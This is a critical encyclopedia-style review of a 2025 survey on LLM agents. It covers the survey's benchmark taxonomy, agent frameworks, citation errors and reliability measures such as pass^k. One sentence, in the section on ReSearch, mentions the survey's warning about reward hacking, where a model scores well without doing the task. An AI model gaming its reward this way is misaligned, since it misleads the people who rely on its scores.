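# "From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents": the review by Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah

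## The review, its authors and its reception

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) is a survey article by Mohamed Amine Ferrag, Norbert Tihanyi and Merouane Debbah about AI systems that carry out tasks for users. The authors posted it on 28 April 2025 on arXiv, a server where researchers publish papers without waiting for peer review, and posted a second version in March 2026. They describe the field as fragmented and try to bring together the tests researchers use to compare these systems, the software developers use to build them, the jobs people give them, and the standards the systems use to exchange messages.

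### Models, agents and benchmarks

Each of these systems is built around a large language model (LLM). An LLM learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama are examples.

Suppose an employee asks for a train to Munich on Friday that arrives before noon and fits the company's travel budget. A language model alone can write a plausible reply, but its training text contains neither Friday's timetable nor the company's budget, and it cannot buy a ticket. An AI agent is a system in which an LLM plans, calls tools to get missing information or take actions, processes the results and continues until the task is done. Here the model first writes a search request. The software around it runs the search, finds two trains that arrive in time, at 79 and 110 euros, and adds them to the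 model's input. The model then requests a search of the company's documents, and the software adds the paragraph of the travel policy that sets a limit of 90 euros. The model picks the cheaper train and calls the booking tool. If the last seat has gone, the tool returns an error to the model, which can search again or request instructions from the employee. Otherwise the process ends with a confirmation number.

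Looking up the travel policy is a small example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and gives them to the model to base its answer on. Ferrag and colleagues present RAG as a remedy for the outdated or invented answers that models can give because they learned from a fixed body of text. They use the term "agentic RAG" for systems in which agents direct the search and refine it over several rounds.

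A multi-agent system would split the same job among several agents that send each other messages. One might search for trains while another checks fares against the policy and a third makes the booking. Each agent then works with instructions and tools suited to its part, but the system needs more messages, and a detail such as the arrival time can be left out of them.

To test whether one agent books trains better than another, researchers need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It might consist of 200 travel requests, each paired with the correct final booking, and the score would be the number the agent gets right. τ-bench, one of the benchmarks in the review, similarly compares the state of a database after a conversation with the state the task calls for.

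### Authors, versions and contents

The first version lists Ferrag, the corresponding author, at Guelma University in Algeria; Tihanyi at the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Eötvös Loránd University in Hungary; and Debbah at Khalifa University, also in the Emirates. The three had already worked together on computer security. With two colleagues they built CyberMetric (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions that tests a model's knowledge of the subject. Ferrag and Tihanyi also helped make CASTLE (2025), which uses 250 small hand-written programs to test how well language models and conventional tools find security flaws in code. A month before the review, the three posted *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a survey of how developers train models to reason. In June 2025 they and other colleagues posted *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, on attacks against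 agents.

The second version of the review, from 2026, changes the affiliations, adds a sentence to the abstract and lengthens the reference list from 225 entries to 235. It also adds two subsections on agents and more detail on the messages that the protocols carry. The authors did not update the test results, so the revision still presents scores from early 2025 as current. In the first version, for example, they report that leading models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answer fewer than 10% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 3,000 expert-level academic questions, but later models have far exceeded that figure.

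Both versions have six main sections: an introduction, a discussion of earlier surveys, the benchmarks, the agents themselves, open problems and a conclusion. Ferrag and colleagues list six contributions:

- a table comparing benchmarks that appeared between 2019 and 2025;
- a taxonomy, or classification, of about 60 benchmarks;
- an account of agent frameworks from 2023 to 2025, the software libraries that supply the parts from which developers build agents;
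- a survey of applications, from materials science and healthcare to finance;
- a survey of three protocols: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent Communication Protocol and Agent2Agent Protocol, which connect agents to each other;
- recommendations for future research.

The review's parts differ greatly in depth. In the first version, about two of the main text's 39 pages cover protocols, and fewer than two cover open problems. Each of the six subsections on open problems relies on one recent paper. The subsection on why multi-agent systems fail, for instance, summarises one study of five frameworks on 150 tasks, in which human annotators identified 14 kinds of failure. The subsection is a useful pointer to that study, but it doesn't compare the study with other work on the same question.

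The conclusion also fits the rest of the review poorly. It lists mixture-of-experts models (networks that use only some of their parts for each input) among the topics the authors analysed, and it discusses ways of training a model to reason, such as reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. The body has no heading for either topic. The passage would fit better at the end of *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, and readers who start with the conclusion will expect a rather different article.

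### How the authors chose the literature

Ferrag and colleagues call their review "comprehensive" in the subtitle but do not explain how they found or selected their material. They give no databases, search terms, cut-off date or exclusion criteria. They describe the earlier surveys they discuss as "the most relevant studies" but do not say how they judged relevance.

The web sources in the reference list have access dates from 3 February to 14 April 2025, so the authors apparently gathered much of the material in the ten weeks or so before they posted the review. Most of the other entries are preprints. The authors date 11 of the 25 benchmarks in the two summary tables to 2025, within four months of publication. Such recent material made the review very current in April 2025, but it also made the scores age quickly.

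For comparison, Chowa, Alvi and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly the same subject four months later in *From Language to Action* and described their procedure. They searched leading conferences and journals for work published since 2023 and listed their 11 initial search terms, including "LLM-based agents" and "tool-augmented LLMs". They then applied inclusion and exclusion criteria and scored each paper on eight themes, such as its treatment of tools or training. This left 108 papers, 75 of them from top-ranked conferences. They also reported that 46 papers came from China, 42 from the United States and 20 from other countries.

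A second team could try to repeat that search, check whether it finds the same papers, and see what the rules excluded. By concentrating on peer-reviewed work in highly ranked venues, Chowa and colleagues left out much of the newest research, since many papers in this field first circulate as preprints. Ferrag and colleagues included that research, which is a defensible choice for a catalogue of what exists. The missing search procedure matters more when they draw general conclusions, because a gap in the review may reflect a gap in the field or only in their reading.

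Tihanyi and Ferrag helped to write three of the 25 benchmarks in the summary tables: CyberMetric, CASTLE and Dynamic Intelligence Assessment, which varies the details of its questions between attempts. Only three of the 25 deal exclusively with security, and two of those are the authors' own. Researchers naturally know their own benchmarks best, and the authors may well have had good reasons for including these, but readers can't check because the review doesn't state a rule for selecting benchmarks.

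### The claim to be the first

Ferrag and colleagues argue that earlier surveys typically cover one or two aspects of the subject, and that theirs is the first to systematically combine benchmarks, frameworks, applications, protocols and open problems. To support this, they include a table of 13 surveys from 2024 and 2025, in which they mark whether each covers these five topics fully, partly or not at all.

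The choice of surveys favours the review. Eight of the 13 are limited to one field or one kind of agent: two cover software engineering, and the others cover healthcare, game theory, agents that operate graphical interfaces, personal assistants, scientific discovery and chemistry. Readers would not expect a survey of chemistry agents to compare communication protocols. Even so, "one or two aspects" understates what some of these specialised surveys cover. By the review's own summary, the survey of scientific discovery by Gridach and colleagues (2025) discusses four of the five matters: evaluation metrics, implementation frameworks, applications in several sciences, and open challenges. The summary does not mention protocols.

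The table also omits *Large Language Model Agent*, a general survey that Luo, Zhang and colleagues posted on 27 March 2025. They organise the field around how developers construct agents, how agents collaborate and how they improve over time. They also cover benchmarks and datasets, development tools, communication protocols, security and privacy, and applications from astronomy to games. Their discussion of how to construct agents draws on well-known frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT. All five of the ingredients that Ferrag and colleagues name are therefore present in some form, so Ferrag and colleagues' claim to be first does not hold as worded. The survey appeared only a month before their review, and they may not have seen it before they finished, but they could have mentioned it and softened the claim in the second version.

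Ferrag and colleagues could defend a narrower claim more easily. Google announced the Agent2Agent Protocol only in April 2025, after Luo and colleagues had posted their survey, so a side-by-side comparison of that protocol with the other two was new or nearly new. The benchmark catalogue also distinguishes the review, since the survey by Luo and colleagues is mainly about the design of agents. The word "systematically" is harder to defend because the review has no stated method of selection and covers open problems so briefly.

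A more basic fault is that one row of the table cites the wrong paper. The row describes a study by "Chen et al." of role-playing agents, which are LLM-based systems that imitate human behaviour. According to the review, the study covered 1,676 papers published between January 2021 and December 2024 and identified six attributes of agents, seven attributes of tasks and seven evaluation metrics. But the reference is to a survey of long chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. The first author of that survey is also called Chen, which probably explains the mix-up. The error remains in the second version.

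Other references are also misplaced. In the introduction to the first version, the citation for GPT-4 leads to a document about o1, a different OpenAI model. Ferrag and colleagues cite a survey on using language models as judges for a statement about generating images and video from text. To support the claim that agents can design experiments and reduce research costs, they cite their own survey of reasoning and the technical reports on GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, which cover general-purpose models, not automated research. The discussion of earlier surveys describes one survey of software engineering twice in almost the same words, the second time as "a complementary study", and repeats itself in the same way about a survey of multi-agent systems.

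The citations in the benchmark tables are more accurate. All 25 entries cite the right work, although some of the years disagree. SimpleQA and FineTasks, for instance, appear under 2023 in the table and 2024 in the reference list. The review is therefore more reliable as an index to benchmarks than as evidence for the general statements in its opening pages, which are best checked against the original papers.

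### How later work has used it

Other researchers began to cite the review within months. Chowa and colleagues cite it as a preprint, as does *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (November 2025).

Chowa and colleagues go further and grade the review. They compare seven earlier surveys with their own, giving each survey a tick or a cross on each of seven research questions. The first row, "Ferrag et al.", cites this review. It receives ticks for tools, frameworks, reasoning and memory, evaluation, and limitations, and crosses for the first and fifth questions.

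The meaning of the first cross is not entirely clear, because Chowa and colleagues word that question in two ways. Where they discuss the table, they ask which baseline LLMs researchers build their agents on. In their account of methods, they ask about the architectures and training mechanisms that let a model behave like an agent. The fifth question concerns the effect of prompting and fine-tuning, meaning how developers phrase a model's instructions and how they train it further for a particular use. The review mentions methods that train models on recorded examples of agents at work, and it describes ReSearch, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when to search for information. But it has no section that compares these approaches, so the second cross seems fair.

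This is mild criticism. None of the seven earlier surveys gets a tick for the fifth question, and only two get one for the first. Chowa and colleagues give no rule for awarding ticks, and they award their own work all seven. They also credit the review with a taxonomy of agents, which is slightly inaccurate, since Ferrag and colleagues propose a taxonomy of benchmarks.

The grid is more informative about originality. Two general surveys from 2024 have the same pattern of ticks and crosses as the review: *A Survey on Large Language Model Based Autonomous Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, and *Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents*, by Cheng and colleagues. Neither appears in Ferrag and colleagues' own table of 13 surveys or in the first version's reference list. The grid has no column for protocols or applications, two of the five areas in which the review claims to be ahead,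 so the match does not make the three works equivalent. It does suggest that the result depends largely on which columns are chosen, both in the grid and in Ferrag and colleagues' table.

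## How it classifies benchmarks and applications

Ferrag and colleagues sort the benchmarks into eight categories in a figure, mostly by subject, and rate each one on four attributes in a table. The abstract mentions about 60 benchmarks, and the table has 66 rows.

### Categories and ratings

Each category appears below with one of its benchmarks.

| Category | Example | What the example contains |
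|---|---|---|
| Academic and general knowledge reasoning | MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
| Mathematical problem solving | MGSM | Grade-school maths problems in several languages |
| Code and software engineering | SWE-Lancer | More than 1,400 freelance programming jobs |
| Factual grounding and retrieval | SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions |
| Domain-specific evaluations | MedChain | Clinical decisions that unfold interactively |
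| Multimodal, visual and embodied evaluations | OmniDocBench | Documents from which a model extracts the content |
| Task selection | FineTasks | Test tasks that give reliable results in nine languages |
| Agentic and interactive evaluations | τ-bench | Customer-service conversations in which an agent uses tools |

Some of these categories describe a subject, such as mathematics, and others describe what a system has to do. Many benchmarks would fit two of them. Ferrag and colleagues put AppWorld, which tests interactive coding agents, under code. More oddly, they put GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") under factual grounding and retrieval, although its makers wanted questions that a web search would not answer.

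The category "task selection" is called "task orchestration" in the abstract. Orchestration usually means coordinating several steps or agents, but FineTasks, which falls in this category, is a method for choosing tests. Its developers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried 185 candidate tasks and kept the 96 that measured models most reliably. MultiAgentBench, which does test coordination, is listed under agentic evaluations.

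In the second layer, Ferrag and colleagues mark whether a benchmark tests agents and whether it is multimodal, meaning that it uses images or other media as well as text. They also grade its diversity and the reasoning it demands as High, Medium or Low, but give no criteria for these grades. In some rows they write "Moderate" instead of "Medium" without explaining whether the two differ.

Another reason the reasoning grades are hard to use is that 55 of the 66 benchmarks get a High, including MGSM's school problems. SWE-Lancer gets only a Moderate, although its jobs paid up to $32,000 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed just 26.2% of the independent programming tasks. This ranking may be right in some sense of "reasoning", but Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah don't say which. The yes-or-no columns are more useful because readers can check them against the original papers.

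### GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that people find simple in concept but that take several steps to answer. One easy question is how many people enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial with acne patients, according to a US government website. An assistant has to find the right page and report the number, 90. A hard question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant must identify the one who looks smaller, find out which astronaut group he belonged to, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space, ignoring those who never flew.

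The questions are divided into three levels by how many steps and tools the human annotators needed to solve them. Level 1 takes at most one tool and about five steps, level 2 takes a combination of tools and roughly five to ten steps, and level 3 has no limit on either. Every question has one short correct answer, so a program can mark the responses. The program checks only the answer, so an assistant that reaches it through faulty steps still gets credit.

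Humans scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins, which were add-on tools for ChatGPT, scored 15%. Ferrag and colleagues repeat both figures but don't explain how Mialon and colleagues obtained them. The human score comes from paid annotators who were checking the questions for ambiguity. For GPT-4, Mialon and colleagues had to choose plugins by hand for each question, guessing which would help most. They therefore call the 15% an estimate of what GPT-4 might do if it could select stable tools itself, and warn that others could not easily reproduce it. Even with these plugins, GPT-4 solved none of the level 3 questions.

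The review classifies GAIA as multimodal, and its table rates the benchmark High for diversity and reasoning but marks it as not agentic. The multimodal label is reasonable, since some questions come with an image, a spreadsheet or a sound recording. Marking it as not agentic is a mistake, because an assistant that searches the web, reads a page and decides what to look up next is acting as an agent. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) also describes GAIA as a test of multi-step agentic reasoning. The review does count BrowseComp, another test of finding information on the web, as agentic, so GAIA should not be excluded for never requiring a system to change anything, for example by posting a comment or booking a meeting.

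Scores have risen a good deal since 2023. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares 14 models on GAIA's 165 public questions. The best result is 64.8%, which Claude Opus 4 achieved at a high reasoning setting for $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also at a high setting and in the same agent software, came within a point of that for $122. Claude Opus 4 at its ordinary setting, in different software, scored 57.6% and cost $1,686. A GAIA score therefore reflects the model, software and settings together. These results date from October 2025, before the current generation of models, so 64.8% is probably well below what the best systems could reach in late 2026.

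### Humanity's Last Exam

Mialon and colleagues looked for questions that are easy for people, but Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* that only specialists can answer. They offered $500,000 in prizes, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

The organisers first gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions remained and went to human reviewers. The exam had 3,000 questions when Ferrag and colleagues described it, and it has 2,500 in the updated paper. About 14% of them include an image. Roughly a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

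The early scores were low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.5% for DeepSeek-R1, which took only the text questions. Phan and colleagues note that this was partly by design, since they had removed questions that models could answer. The scores are therefore better evidence that the filter worked than of how far models lagged behind experts in general. The models' confidence is more telling. The researchers asked them to rate their certainty in each answer, and they often gave high ratings to wrong answers.

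Ferrag and colleagues place Humanity's Last Exam under academic and general knowledge reasoning. They mark it as multimodal and not agentic, and rate it High for diversity and reasoning. This classification fits the exam as Phan and colleagues ran it, with a model answering from what it had learned.

Developers now also run Humanity's Last Exam with tools, which makes it partly a test of agents. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to a web summary of Anthropic's tests titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers. Most of the rise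 in scores since early 2025 therefore seems to come from better models, with tools adding some points.

The exam is already losing its place as a frontier test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original among its "legacy" evaluations and uses a newer version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index. Phan and colleagues had predicted that models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. They also cautioned that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with known answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research.

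### Errors in the benchmark tables

Several other entries don't match the original work, some only in their dates. Ferrag and colleagues correctly date GAIA to 2023 in the large table but give a different year elsewhere. They date MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, to 2025, although it appeared in 2024.

The date of FACTS Grounding matters more. This benchmark tests whether a model's long answers stay faithful to a document it has received. The table dates it to 2023, but it came out in 2024, as did the three models that judge the answers (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Ferrag and colleagues group FACTS Grounding and SimpleQA, also misdated and also from 2024, with DROP and MMLU as "pioneering efforts" and describe a progression from simple tests of knowledge to complex tests of agents. With the right dates, two of their seven early benchmarks come after GAIA.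 Some researchers kept making short factual tests while others built tests for agents, so the progression was less orderly than the review suggests.

Other errors concern what a benchmark measures. JudgeBench tests language models that judge other models' answers. The review's table describes it correctly, but the discussion lists it under "judicial reasoning", as if it were about courts. The figure also places it among the agentic benchmarks, while the table marks it as non-agentic. The discussion gives BLADE and Dyn-VQA as examples of code generation, although the table describes BLADE as a test of scientific discovery from data and Dyn-VQA as a test of answering questions about images. The table also has a row for "Codex", which is the name of an OpenAI model. The benchmark that OpenAI introduced with it is HumanEval.

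The description of DABStep is the most misleading. Ferrag and colleagues present it as a Hugging Face method that improves models by breaking problems into steps, and they report that the best model using it succeeds only 16% of the time. DABStep (Data Agent Benchmark for Multi-step Reasoning) is actually a set of more than 450 data-analysis tasks based on work at the payments company Adyen, which an agent solves by combining data files with written documentation. The 16% is a score on those tasks. It shows only that they were hard for the agents of early 2025, but someone relying on the review would conclude that a technique had failed. The table also marks DABStep as non-agentic, despite the word "agent" in its name, and does the same with SWE-PolyBench, which it describes as "Evaluation of coding agents".

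### The authors' own security benchmarks

The review's descriptions of CyberMetric, Dynamic Intelligence Assessment (DIA) and CASTLE, the benchmarks its authors helped write, are among its more detailed. It classifies CyberMetric under domain-specific evaluations, DIA under multimodal ones and CASTLE under code, so a reader interested in security has to search three categories.

GPT-3.5 wrote CyberMetric's questions from standards, research papers and books, and human experts spent over 200 hours checking them. The benchmark has four versions, with between 80 and 10,000 questions. The researchers tested 25 models and gave the shortest version to people, who could not look anything up. GPT-4o and several other large models beat the human participants, while small models such as Llama 3 8B scored lower. But eighty questions are a narrow basis for comparing people with machines, and recognising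 the right answer among four is much easier than finding an intruder in a network.

DIA varies its questions, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory. A cryptography problem, for instance, might come back with a different key and message. The questions cover mathematics, computer science and security, and some include a PDF, a visual puzzle or a compiled program. DIA also introduced four measures of how consistent a model is and how well it judges its own ability. The 25 models tested often got even simple questions wrong when their form changed. GPT-4o without tools tended to overrate its mathematical ability, and the ChatGPT version did better because it could use tools. OpenAI's o1-mini was especially good at judging which tasks it could handle.

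CASTLE's programs cover 25 common kinds of security weakness. The researchers used them to compare ten language models with 13 static analysers, which examine code without running it, and two formal verification tools, which try to prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur. The verification tools raised few false alarms but missed weaknesses that their method does not cover. The static analysers often raised so many false alarms that developers would have to check many warnings by hand. The language models did well on short pieces of code, but as the code grew they became less accurate and reported more problems that did not exist. Since CASTLE's programs are all small, good performance on them may not carry over to a real codebase.

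### Applications in eleven fields

The catalogue of applications covers materials science, biomedical research, academic ideation (finding and developing research ideas), software engineering, synthetic data generation, chemical reasoning, mathematics, geographic information systems, multimedia, healthcare and finance. Most entries summarise one system from one paper. The sorting is again loose. Ferrag and colleagues discuss the StarWhisper Telescope System, which automates astronomical observations, under materials science, next to an agent that answers questions about materials. Astronomy is not one of the eleven fields, which may be why they placed the telescope system there. They also write that the two systems have "revolutionized" work in materials science, a description that does not fit a system for astronomy.

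The results in the catalogue come from very different tests. GeneAgent, a biomedical agent, proposes what a set of genes does together and checks its proposal against biological databases. Its developers tested it on 1,106 gene sets and found it more accurate than GPT-4 alone. ChemAgent, which builds a library of solved problems and draws on it for new ones, improved GPT-4's performance on four sets of chemistry problems, by 46% in the best case. In their section on frameworks, Ferrag and colleagues report a trial in which Claude 3.5 operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It completed 16 of 20 tasks that the researchers had put together themselves, ranging from web searches to games.

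We can't tell from these figures whether agents are better at using computers than at chemistry. One number is a success rate on 20 tasks, another is a gain over a particular model, and nobody knows how hard the gene sets are compared with the chemistry problems. Results can be compared when most of the conditions stay the same. A good example in the review is FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require information from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40% correctly from memory and 66% when it could retrieve articles in several steps. The model and the questions were the same, so the difference is good evidence that retrieval helped.

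The catalogue helps readers find out what people have tried and trace the original papers. It is much weaker as evidence that agents are ready for use in these fields, because developers often test their own systems. Ferrag and colleagues also describe no search procedure, so readers can't tell how many disappointing attempts are missing.

A success rate from one round of testing is also a poor measure of consistency. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed every time, over repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task.

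## Reasoning methods, agent frameworks and their reliability

A model that counts coffee mugs correctly once may fail on the next attempt, and an agent has more chances to fail because it takes many steps.

### The agent loop

Ferrag and colleagues add one step before the cycle of planning, reasoning and tool calls in the train booking, and one after it. The developer first gives the agent a role, and at the end the system evaluates whether the outcome is satisfactory. If it isn't, the agent tries again.

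Their main example is an agent that handles meeting requests by email. Its developers built it with LangChain, a library for connecting language models to tools. Suppose a client asks to move Tuesday's call to Thursday afternoon:

1. Ordinary software extracts the sender, the request and the dates from the email.
2. A prompt tells the model that it is a scheduling assistant and passes on the extracted details.
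3. The model plans in a "scratchpad", a space for working notes. It writes that it needs a free slot before it can change the booking.
4. It calls a tool named checkAvailability, and the booking system replies that Thursday at 3 p.m. is free.
5. The model reads the reply and calls modifyBooking. If the slot had been taken, it would have gone back to step 4 with another time.

The model makes decisions only in steps 3 to 5. The first two steps run the same way for every email, which leaves the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

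"From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents" doesn't specify who or what decides that an outcome is satisfactory. If the model judges its own work, it may not notice that it misread a date, and the booking system will confirm a meeting on the wrong day. The review also attributes "continuous learning" to agents, which doesn't fit this example. The scratchpad gives the model more text to work from during one job but doesn't change the model.

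### LangChain, CrewAI, Swarm and the Agents SDK

Agent frameworks supply the code for this loop. They differ mainly in who picks the next step and where the system keeps its state, meaning the conversation so far and facts such as a customer's account number.

| Framework | Who picks the next step | Where the state is |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | The model, from tools that the developer defines | The scratchpad and conversation history |
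| CrewAI | Mostly the developer, who sets out the tasks and their order; agents can also delegate | The crew, which passes results between tasks |
| Swarm | The active agent, which can hand over to another agent | The program that calls Swarm |
| Agents SDK | The active agent, within limits that the developer sets | A context object and the conversation history |

CrewAI suits jobs that people would divide by profession. A developer might create researcher, analyst and writer agents, give each a task, and have them work in sequence or in parallel. In OpenAI's Swarm, the agents choose which agent acts next as the work proceeds. For example, a general support agent that receives a question about prices can return the name of a "Sales Agent", which then takes over the conversation.

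Swarm stores nothing between runs. The developer's program supplies the starting agent, the messages and any variables, and gets back updated versions of all three. This makes it easy to inspect what each agent received, but if the program leaves out an account number, for example, the next agent won't have it. OpenAI's Agents SDK keeps Swarm's handovers between agents and adds help with managing state, guardrails that check an agent's inputs or outputs, and tracing, which records each step for developers to examine.

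OpenAI replaced Swarm with the Agents SDK in March 2025. Ferrag and colleagues still list the two separately in the second version of their review, without mentioning the replacement. LangChain, CrewAI and the Agents SDK remain under active development in 2026.

The review's table of eight frameworks also includes entries that aren't frameworks in this sense. The "GUI Agent" entry is a trial of Claude 3.5 operating a computer, and Agentic Reasoning is a research method.

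The review offers little evidence for choosing between frameworks. Its one direct comparison is between OctoTools and three others: AutoGen, GPT-Functions and LangChain. OctoTools, which combines standard tool descriptions with a planner and a program that carries out the plan, beat them by up to 10.6%. The comparison was fair in that all four had the same tools, but the figure is a best case and comes from OctoTools' developers.

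### Four ways to improve reasoning

The review discusses four methods for improving the reasoning step. It presents Agentic Reasoning among the frameworks and the other three among the open problems.

Agentic Reasoning gives a model three helper agents. One searches the web, another writes and runs code, and the third builds a "mind map", a graph of facts and the logical relations between them. In a long research task, the model can consult the map instead of rereading everything. According to the review, the method clearly outperformed ordinary RAG systems and closed-source models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on specialised research tasks. The review does not report how much each agent contributed.

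Meta Chain-of-Thought is a proposal to teach models the search that leads to a solution, as well as the solution itself. Training examples such as textbook proofs show the route that worked but leave out the dead ends. The proposed method is to write out whole searches as text, including wrong turns and returns to earlier steps, and train a model on them. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The review reports no test results for this proposal and lists several open questions, such as how much the method gains from larger models and what role programs that check the reasoning should play.

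Chain-of-Tools helps a language model choose from very large collections of tools. Developers usually describe tools in the prompt, with examples of their use, but thousands of descriptions would make the prompt unmanageable. Chain-of-Tools instead uses the model's internal representation of meaning to find a suitable tool as it reasons. The model stays frozen, meaning it isn't retrained, and can use tools that were absent from the training examples. The method outperformed its baselines on four datasets, one of which its developers made for the purpose.

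ReSearch trains a model to decide when to search. Suppose a question asks which river runs through an architect's birthplace. The model writes some reasoning and then a search request in a marked format. The software inserts the results, and the model continues, perhaps with a second search for the river. It is then rewarded for answering correctly and keeping to the format. Training takes much less work to prepare because nobody has to write example solutions showing where to search. The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 this way and got strong results on questions that require several facts.

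However, the reward in ReSearch is crude because it gives a lucky guess as much credit as a careful search, and almost none to a sound search that ends in a small mistake. Ferrag and colleagues suggest partial credit for good intermediate steps, and they warn of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly. They also ask how the method would handle tools other than search, such as calculators and databases.

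### The conclusion and the reasoning survey

The out-of-place passage in the review's conclusion names four ways to make models reason better:

- inference-time scaling, which gives a model more computation while it answers;
- reinforcement learning alone;
- supervised fine-tuning, or further training on worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning;
- distillation.

The closest passages in the body are the short accounts of ReSearch and Meta Chain-of-Thought. In the conclusion, Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah also claim to have demonstrated that combinations of these methods "foster emergent reasoning behaviors" in Qwen and Llama models, but the review contains no such demonstration.

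Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, do cover these subjects. The abstract and introduction of that earlier survey match the review's conclusion closely:

| | Review's conclusion | Reasoning survey |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | "inference-time scaling, pure reinforcement learning" | "inference-time scaling, pure reinforcement learning" |
| Models | DeepSeek-R1, o1, o3, GPT-4o, Qwen-32B, Llama-based models | DeepSeek-R1, o1, o3, GPT-4o, Qwen-32B, Llama variants |
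| First challenge | "multi-step reasoning without human oversight" | "multi-step reasoning without human supervision" |
| Second challenge | "balancing structured guidance with model flexibility" | "balancing structured prompts with flexibility" |
| Third challenge | "integrating long-context retrieval at scale" | "enhancing long-context retrieval" |

The passage is still in the review's second version.

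In the reasoning survey, Ferrag and colleagues analyse 27 models from 2023 to 2025 and sort training methods into six groups. They find that large-scale reinforcement learning has produced models that work through problems in long chains of steps, which helps with mathematics and programming. But these models can reason for longer than a problem requires, and an early error can carry through to later steps.

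One remedy they discuss is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This works better than other forms of checking, but paying people to label the steps is expensive. The OmegaPRM algorithm avoids this expense by producing the labels automatically, and its developers collected more than 1.5 million of them. ReSearch lacks this kind of finer-grained reward, so readers interested in reasoning methods will get more from the earlier survey than from the review's conclusion.

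### Consistency and pass^k

An employer who hands meeting requests to an agent needs it to work every day. Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks an agent completes in one attempt, which doesn't measure this reliability. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate attempts.

If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8 to the power of 8, or about 17%. Pass@k is a different measure, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which for the same eight attempts is over 99.99%.

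To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If eight of ten attempts succeed, both attempts are successful in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, so pass^2 for that task is 62%.

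Agents with the same average success rate of 80% can differ greatly in reliability. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, of 17%. An agent that always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest has a pass^8 of 80%. The second agent is much easier to use because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

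τ-bench tests agents on customer service, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a set of tools and a written policy, for example on which tickets it may refund. A second language model plays the customer and reveals what it wants over the course of the conversation. The customer's wording changes between attempts, while the correct final state of the database stays the same. An agent can fail by changing the wrong order, breaking the policy or dealing with only part of a request.

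GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks in a single attempt. Ferrag and colleagues write that such agents succeed on less than half of the tasks, but this is true only of the airline tasks and the 48.2% average, not of the shop tasks. GPT-4o completed fewer than 25% of the shop tasks in all eight of eight attempts. That is a poor result, but the figure would have been only about 2% if GPT-4o had had the same 61.2% chance on every task. It must have handled some tasks fairly dependably and others hardly ever.

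These results are from 2024, and newer agents are better but still inconsistent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, which measures success in all 20 runs, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.31%, but second on pass^20, with 46.89%. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%.

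Even these pass^20 figures slightly overstate reliability, because the benchmark raises each task's observed success rate to the power of 20, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 still contributes about 36%. GPT-5.2 has a pass^20 of 11.75%, but it succeeded every time on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

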